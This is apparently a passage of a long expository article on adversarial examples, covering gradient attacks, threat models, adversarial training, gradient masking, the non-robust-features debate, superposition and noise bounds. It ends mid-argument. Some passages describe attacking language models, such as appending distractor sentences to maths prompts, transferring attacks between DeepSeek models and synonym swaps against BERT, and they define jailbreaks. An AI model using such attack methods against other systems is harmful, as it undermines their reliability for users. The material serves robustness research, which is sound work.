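# What adversarial vulnerability says about a system's general fragility and its likely attack routes

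## Adversarial examples and the two claims made about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration can be so slight that a person sees no difference. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. By 2004, spammers were getting past simple statistical filters by adding harmless words to their messages. The subject became a large research field only after 2013, when researchers found that the best image classifiers of the time had the same weakness.

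People draw two conclusions from adversarial examples. The proxy claim is that adversarial vulnerability measures a system's general fragility, so a model easily fooled by doctored pixels will probably do badly in fog, on unfamiliar data or under other attacks. The signal claim is that a vulnerability found in testing shows how real attackers could strike. The existence of adversarial examples is not enough to establish either claim.

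### The discovery in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched numerically for tiny changes to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and they reliably found them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training images.

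That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. A network in training has a cost, a number that is high when its answers are wrong. The gradient of that cost shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the cost up. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

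$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the cost and η the change added to the image. In the best-known demonstration, the method altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled it a gibbon. The value of ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

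Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that tiny changes can fool deep networks because the networks behave in a nearly linear way. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction moves the total by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total moves by a negligible 0.003 for three inputs, but by about 3 for the 3,072 values of a small colour image, which can easily change the answer. This is one of several hypotheses. A later rival attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse.

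MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.25, the one-step attack made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a deeper network get 89.4% wrong. A shift of 0.25 is quite visible, but people can still read the digits.

Attackers who target text change or add words instead of adjusting pixels. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended irrelevant sentences to maths problems given to language models trained to reason step by step. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

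There, it is easy to see that the correct answer has not changed. Word swaps are harder to judge. In a valid example from *Breaking BERT* (2025), "craving" replaces "dying" and "petite" replaces "little" in a positive comment, and the sentiment stays the same. But in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked four word-substitution methods for attacking BERT, a widely used language model, and found that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. If the meaning has changed, a changed answer may not be a mistake. Much of the apparent fragility of text classifiers may therefore be due to flaws in the attacks.

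### Threat models and the size of a change

A claim that a model is vulnerable has to specify a threat model, which defines what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of any defence, because without it nobody can test whether the defence works.

The attacker may want to cause any error at all or one particular error. Someone writing malware wants a detector to pass a malicious file as harmless, and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to send inputs and look at the outputs. A perturbation type and a perturbation budget usually define what the attacker may change. The type is a family of allowed changes, such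 as bounded pixel changes, rotations or rewordings, and the budget, ε, is the largest change allowed within that family. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that success rates from different threat models are not comparable, because the success rate for forcing a chosen error and the rate for merely degrading performance measure different risks.

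For images, researchers mostly measure the size of a change r with an ℓp norm:

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |r_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is just the largest change to any single pixel. For an image of three pixels, these are the sizes of three possible changes:

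| Change to the three pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| +0.07, 0, 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 allows the faint change spread over all three pixels but not the concentrated change to one. An ℓ1 budget of 0.07 does the reverse. A model could therefore resist every change within one budget and still fail on a change within the other. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

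### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a given attack, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. The gap between clean and robust accuracy can be very large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked networks with published defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network of the time reached 95% clean accuracy on this set, but several of the defended networks had 0% robust accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

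The main defence that held up is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \Big[ \max_{r \in S} J(\theta, x + r, y) \Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker takes an image x with label y and looks for the allowed change r that makes the cost J, also called the loss, as large as possible. 𝔼 averages this maximum loss over images drawn from the data distribution D. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters θ to make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

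Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the budget if it is outside. The network then trains on the resulting images, and the cycle repeats. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under strong white-box attack. When Athalye and colleagues tried to break it, they still measured 47% accuracy.

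Any guarantee covers only the perturbations in S. A network with a low worst-case loss over small ℓ∞ changes may still do badly on rotations or fog. Anyone who expects it to do better on those as well is relying on something like the proxy claim.

Robust accuracy is also only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it. Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless without removing the model's errors. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still tip pixels to the next level and produce the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found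 that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models stated in the original papers. To attack a defence that uses rounding, they run the network as normal but calculate the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. Warning signs of masking include random search finding errors that a gradient attack misses, or a larger perturbation budget bringing no more success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence can pass the usual checks and still be masking. Masking also affects the evidence for the proxy claim, because if a model only appears to resist one perturbation type, its failure against the others does not show that robustness does not transfer between perturbation types.

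### Chosen changes, random corruptions and shifted data

A classifier that reads road signs can face an attack, a corruption or a distribution shift. An attacker might work out a pattern of stickers that makes this particular classifier misread a particular sign. A corruption is a change no adversary has chosen, such as fog blurring the sign. A distribution shift would occur if the car crossed into a country whose signs look different from those in the training data, though nobody has altered any input. In the min-max formula, the attacker picks the worst r, a corruption is a more or less random r, and a distribution shift replaces D with another distribution.

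*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks, while a tiny chosen change can fool the same networks on virtually any image. The linear explanation is that random changes across thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise added, but these still misclassified at least 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on the same kind of attack to 17.9%.

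Carlini and colleagues use the difference to argue for studying attacks even where no attacker is likely. A system that fails one time in a billion looks perfect under ordinary testing, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but a determined adversary may find it directly. An adversary's inability to find a failure is strong evidence that none will occur by chance, at least among the changes the adversary was free to try. The reverse argument is much weaker, because an adversary's success proves that a failure exists but gives very little information about how often fog or a dirty lens would cause it.

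### Two kinds of transfer

The word "transfer" has two meanings in this literature. Robustness transfer means that a model's robustness to one type of perturbation also holds against another, while attack transfer means that an attack built on one model also works on a different model. Rajeev and colleagues used attack transfer to find the cat sentence. They searched for distracting sentences on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then used them against the stronger DeepSeek R1.

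Evidence for attack transfer, which hurts defenders, is not evidence for robustness transfer, which helps them, or vice versa. Models that learn from similar data may share a weakness that would let an attack on one work on another, even if that weakness is unrelated to each model's other weaknesses.

### What each claim predicts

The proxy claim dates from soon after the discovery of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail on other inputs. In their view, adversarial examples showed that the networks had not learned the concepts behind the labels. Carlini and colleagues make a narrower, one-way version of the claim. They write that a failure to resist small ℓp changes "almost certainly" implies a failure to resist more realistic attacks, though the reverse does not follow from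 success. They do not test this judgement.

If the proxy claim is right, models that resist one type of perturbation should tend to resist others, and fixing one weakness should reduce others. If adversarial weaknesses are isolated bugs, neither should happen. The first prediction could also hold without the second. Scores on different tests might rise together because larger models with better data do well on all of them, even if making any one of these models more robust to pixel changes does nothing for its performance in fog. The correlation would then help people choose between models without showing them how to fix one.

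If the signal claim is right, the attacks that turn up in use should resemble the ones testers found. A weakness found with full access to a model should also be usable by someone without that access, whether through attack transfer or trial and error. The same should hold for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Much depends on the attacker's motive. Spammers and malware authors profit directly when a filter fails, but Carlini and colleagues concede that the often-cited attack on a self-driving car's sign recognition may matter little in practice, because few people could make money from it.

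Either claim could be true without the other. A single odd bug in a malware detector is poor evidence of general fragility, but it is very useful to someone trying to get malware past the detector. A vision system might be generally fragile and still never face an adversarial sticker, since anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign.

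## Whether adversarial examples come from learned features or isolated errors

The cause of a model's failure on adversarial images determines how much we can infer from it about the model's other weaknesses. If the attack exploits a pattern that the network uses to classify ordinary images correctly, anything else that disturbs the pattern should cause errors too. An accidental flaw in one network, however, gives little reason to expect errors in fog or in a different network. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which happens, and the evidence now suggests that both do.

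### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so a faint texture that people never notice is as useful as a pair of ears if it predicts "cat" equally well.

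Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for cats, say, and −1 for dogs. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change r in the allowed set S:

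$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\min_{r \in S}\; y \cdot f(x + r)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images but not under attack. Suppose f is exactly +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, so that y·f(x) is always 1. If an attacker can change f by at most 0.1, y·f(x) is still at least 0.9 and the feature is robust. If f instead adds up faint signals from thousands of pixels and the attacker can change it by 3, y·f(x) can fall to −2, and the feature predicts the wrong class. Both features are equally useful on unaltered images, and ordinary training does not favour the robust one.

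A fragile feature can predict the class better than a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose examples form clouds of the same shape. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second coordinate separates the classes more cleanly and gets a weight of 40, against 1 for the first. An average cat scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. The same change to the first coordinate reduces the score by only 0.2.

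Adversarial training in this model provably leaves the estimated means unchanged but raises the estimated variances, with the largest proportional increase where the true variance is smallest. The second coordinate therefore loses most of its weight. The classifier becomes more robust but somewhat less accurate, because it relies less on its best evidence.

### Robust networks from ordinary training

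To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features a deep network uses, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They trained a network adversarially against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5.
2. They fed it a training image, say of a ship, and recorded the activity in the last layer before the output, which holds the features behind the network's decision.
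3. They took a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activity.
4. They labelled the result "ship", and repeated the procedure for the whole training set.
5. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

Any feature that the adversarially trained network ignores should come from the random starting image, so it should have no relation to the new label. As a control, they built another training set with an ordinary network as the filter. They tested every network on the original, unmodified test images, under ℓ2 attack:

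| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

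So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the data are right, although adversarial training produces a much more robust one. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by no more than 2%. The result also held when the new network and the one used as a filter had different designs. This rules out any theory that a standard network design or training algorithm makes adversarial examples unavoidable whatever the data.

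### Learning from labels that look wrong

The more surprising experiment does the opposite, leaving only the non-robust features that could help a network classify images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each training image, and altered the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that the network would assign it to that class. They labelled each altered image with its target class, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

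With randomly chosen targets, the new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would get 10%. With fixed targets, each class always took the label of the next class on the list, so every picture labelled "dog" showed a deer. The network trained on those pictures still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the figures were 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for fixed ones.

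If the alterations had exploited only meaningless quirks of the original network, a new network could not have learned anything from them about real dogs. The version with fixed targets is the better evidence, even though the new network was less accurate, because visible features predict the assigned labels in that training set but the wrong answers on the test. A network that had learned from the visible deer would therefore call a real deer a dog. The new network gave this shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the right one 5.8% of the time.

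With random targets, an attack that pushes an image towards "dog" can also slightly strengthen robust dog features, and a new network can learn from that faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random targets but only 6.81% with the fixed ones, which is worse than guessing. Robust features therefore account for some of the 63.3%, and Goh's linear test gives only a lower bound on how much. He found no such leakage behind the 43.7% for fixed targets.

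Non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones most easily fooled by attacks built on the original network. This counts against the view that adversarial examples are random defects. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, compares that view to expecting bugs in the parts of a hastily written program that its tests did not cover. Different hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bugs.

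### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Distill, an online machine-learning journal, published several comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features.

He trained one network to attack and ten others of the same design from different random starting points. His attack looks for a change that makes the first network give the wrong target label while the other ten still give the right one. In symbols, it minimises

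$$J(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[J(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others and J is the cost. The second term penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks, which should remove most of the patterns that networks have in common.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled its target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary projected gradient descent (99.6%). But only 0.8% of the attacks also worked on a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the ordinary ones. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A new network trained on the ordinary attacks labelled 23.7% of real test images correctly. One trained on his attacks labelled only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned from what the pictures showed, because the alterations contained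 nothing useful.

Nakkiran also gives a toy case in which the data have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which indicates that the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

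He also calls the definitions vacuous, because under them every dataset has non-robust features. The objection has some merit. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a robust one produces a sum that still predicts the label but fails under attack, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. The fixed-target experiment is less open to this objection than the definitions are, since a network relying on such a mixture would have learned the misleading visible part and failed the test.

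Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT (2019) replied to all the comments together in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. The original paper has a footnote to that effect, though its title suggests the stronger claim. They do claim that removing the bugs will not make a network robust as long as it also relies on non-robust features. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of attack transfer, because the examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful were also the ones that did not transfer.

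That is a fair answer, and it means the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The difference between bugs and features matters in practice for the signal claim, because an attack that depends on a bug will rarely work on any model other than the one it was built on.

### Measuring the mixture

If both kinds exist, how many of the adversarial examples that a standard attack finds are bugs? In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each network under attack, they train four copies from different random starting points. They measure how far an attack on the original network shifts the copies' average output, then divide by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means the attack changes the copies' output as much as switching from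 a real image of one class to a real image of the other, such as from a cat to a dog. A score near 0 means the copies' output barely changes, so the attack has probably found a bug in one network.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the mixture depended heavily on the ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
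| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Exploiting bugs apparently takes a smaller change than exploiting features, and a standard attack switches to features once the budget is large enough. These shares describe only the examples the attack found, not all that exist. At 8/255, a standard attack produced almost no bugs, but Nakkiran's attack produced them nearly every time with the same budget.

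Random changes to an image also undo most bugs. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with Nakkiran's method, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured them, as they had with the training images. The network returned to the correct label for about 86% of them, whereas standard adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time. An attacker who has to print a pattern and hold it in front of a camera would presumably prefer the standard kind.

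The clearest sign that these are separate weaknesses is that one can be reduced without the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation doesn't train on altered images, but looks for parameters whose loss stays low even when they are changed slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Adversarial training also protected against bugs at small budgets.

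Crawford and colleagues cast some doubt on the filtered training images as well. In their replication, a network trained on such images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the first network at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most of its failures came from non-robust features, which the filter was supposed to have removed. Filtering images through a robust network evidently does not force the next network to use the same features in the same way.

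The scoring treats anything the copies share as a feature of the data, but the copies have the same design and training method, so they could also share a defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives some reason to worry about this. It tests the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues in three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. The non-robust features become nearly useless there, while robust features work almost as well as the original images. Adversarial examples made under one kind of training hardly transfer to networks trained under another. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that suit one way of training, and two models trained on the same images in different ways could have quite different weaknesses.

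### Fragile patterns and distribution shift

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, who also commented in Distill, thought the discussion was too narrow. Researchers who study distribution shift already accepted that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations in their training data. Gilmer and Hendrycks saw the non-robust features hypothesis as a special case of this explanation. On this view, an adversarial example is the result of searching for the worst possible shift close to the original data.

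Their main evidence is that a network can classify photographs using fine detail that people can't see. Researchers had put ImageNet pictures through an extreme filter that keeps only high-frequency content, meaning rapid variation from one pixel to the next. The results look plain grey to people, but a network trained and tested on them still classified 50% correctly among a thousand categories, where guessing would get 0.1%. Nobody had added anything to these images, so the invisible patterns must occur naturally.

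A network that can use such patterns when it has nothing else may not rely on them when it can also use shapes. Gilmer and Hendrycks therefore cite a test in which researchers added a wave-like pattern of a single frequency to each test image. An ordinary network handled low frequencies well but made errors at medium and high ones. Adversarial training reduced the errors at medium and high frequencies but increased them at low ones, which fits with the harm it does in fog. In their view, adversarially trained networks are "not 'robust'" in general, because the training merely replaces reliance on one set of superficial patterns with reliance on another. They also say that any network that makes errors under random noise should be expected to have adversarial examples, a link that other work has made mathematically precise.

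Engstrom and colleagues agreed with much of this. They accepted that small ℓp changes are a tiny part of what models ought to withstand, and said that finding other invisible but useful patterns would strengthen their case. But they disputed that the field had always held this view. They said most researchers had treated errors under noise as a defect that better models would not have, rather than as a result of relying on useful features.

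Gilmer and Hendrycks would not support the proxy claim, even though they trace many kinds of failure to one cause. They believe a fix for one kind of failure can make another worse, so they would not take resistance to small pixel changes as a sign of general robustness.

### Too many features in too little space

A newer explanation looks inside the network. Researchers who study how networks work internally often use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity that stands for some concept, such as fur or wheels. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. When it reads off feature j, it gets some of the others as well:

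$$\text{reading of } j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference in the second term stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature and 1 in total, as much as if the feature itself were fully present.

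Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and then recover them. Making features rarer in the data caused a network to represent more of them. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

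Their evidence from a real image classifier is less direct. Nobody knows how to increase or decrease superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make a real network more robust. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that the formula for attacking the toy network does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

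*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more careful claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, without claiming that it is necessary. The researchers built an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the right answer after any attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features.

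Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. For real photographs, they narrowed the layer before the output of an image classifier and compared the overlaps between classes with how attacks pushed the image towards or away from each class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap between classes in that layer therefore explains a lot about attacks when the layer is very narrow, but rather little when it is wider.

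Superposition can be compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because it could explain why a useful pattern is fragile in a particular network. A pattern that is fragile because it overlaps with others that affect the decision might be robust if the network stored it at right angles to them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images work as training data because the alterations contain mixtures of patterns that the network uses.

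### What the accounts imply for robustness transfer

Most of these experiments used small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes, so their implications for rotations or fog are a matter of inference.

If non-robust features are the main problem, robustness should transfer between two types of perturbation to the extent that both disturb the same features. Small ℓ2 and small ℓ∞ changes probably disturb many of the same faint patterns, so robustness to one should partly transfer to the other. Rotation or fog may disturb quite different patterns. Adversarial training that pushes a network away from fine texture could even make it depend more on contrast, which fog reduces. Gilmer and Hendrycks's distribution-shift view leads to the same expectation, but gives more weight to the possibility that adversarial training makes a network less robust to other perturbations.

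If each bug has its own cause, fixing one would leave the rest, but many bugs can share a cause. In Nakkiran's black and white images, the shared cause was that the network memorised wrong labels, and stopping training early removed the weakness without training on any attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation had a similar effect on small changes to real images. Better training might therefore remove a whole class of errors, even where training against particular attacks would not.

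Superposition gives the most reason to hope that training against one attack will protect against others. If adversarial training reduces the overlaps between features in general, it should weaken every attack that works by adding up interference, including types not used in training. It should help less against fog or noise, because the interference they cause isn't chosen to add up and much of it would cancel. However, Gorton and Lewis found that some adversarially trained toy networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, and they suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount. If so, training could rearrange a network's features to resist the attacks it trained on, with much less benefit against others.

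The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest checking the perturbation budget at which robustness improved before expecting the improvement to transfer. An improvement at 1/255 may mean only that a network has fewer bugs, as it did with sharpness-aware minimisation, which left robust accuracy at 8/255 below 1%. An improvement at 8/255 under a standard attack is more likely to mean that the network relies on different features. Only then would the features account predict any effect on other perturbation types.

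## How errors under random noise relate to worst-case errors

Random noise is the corruption with the firmest mathematical link to adversarial examples. If a classifier gets even a small share of noisy images wrong, most noisy images provably lie very close to an error. This result supports the proxy claim but doesn't prove it, because it covers noisy images rather than clean ones and shows only that noise errors imply nearby adversarial examples. The proxy claim needs the reverse, that adversarial examples imply noise errors.

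The noise here is Gaussian, which means every pixel value gets an independent random change with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Noise of this size makes a photograph grainy, but people can still recognise it.

### The case of a flat boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. They assume that noise never changes the correct label, so everything beyond the boundary is an error, and the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

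Suppose a clean image is at distance d from the boundary, and let w be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Noise r causes an error only if it carries the image at least d in that direction, so that w·r > d. The quantity w·r is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

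$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half.

If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. An attacker needs a change of only that length. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so that length is about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.23 alters each pixel value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step.

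The contrast between the length of the noise and the distance to the error comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, and an error at a distance of 0.23 would not seem surprisingly close.

### Curved boundaries and the isoperimetric inequality

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, limits how much further away the curvature can keep errors.

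Let E be the set of all errors, and let E_t contain every point within distance t of an error. Among all possible error sets that catch a share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space has the fewest noisy copies nearby. For any E, therefore,

$$P(x + r \in E_t) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

At t = 0 the right-hand side is μ. It grows with t and reaches one half when t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), at which point at least half of the noisy copies have an error within distance t. If μ is below one half, it follows that

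$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality for a half-space. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. The flat boundary turns out to be the best case, and any other shape with the same error rate leaves the median noisy copy at least as close to an error. With σ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong | Largest possible median distance to an error |
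|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Roughly doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 requires cutting the error rate under noise from one in a hundred to one in a million. Ford and colleagues conclude that substantial robustness around noisy images requires an error rate of practically zero in large noise. Training methods at the time fell far short of this. A CIFAR-10 network they trained on images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

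### Why the theorem leaves out the clean image

The inequality applies only to the noisy copies of a photograph, not to the original. For example, suppose a classifier is right about every image within a distance of 38.96 from a clean 224×224 photograph and wrong about every image further away. With σ = 0.1, the length of the noise is about 38.80, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies fall beyond that distance and are misclassified.

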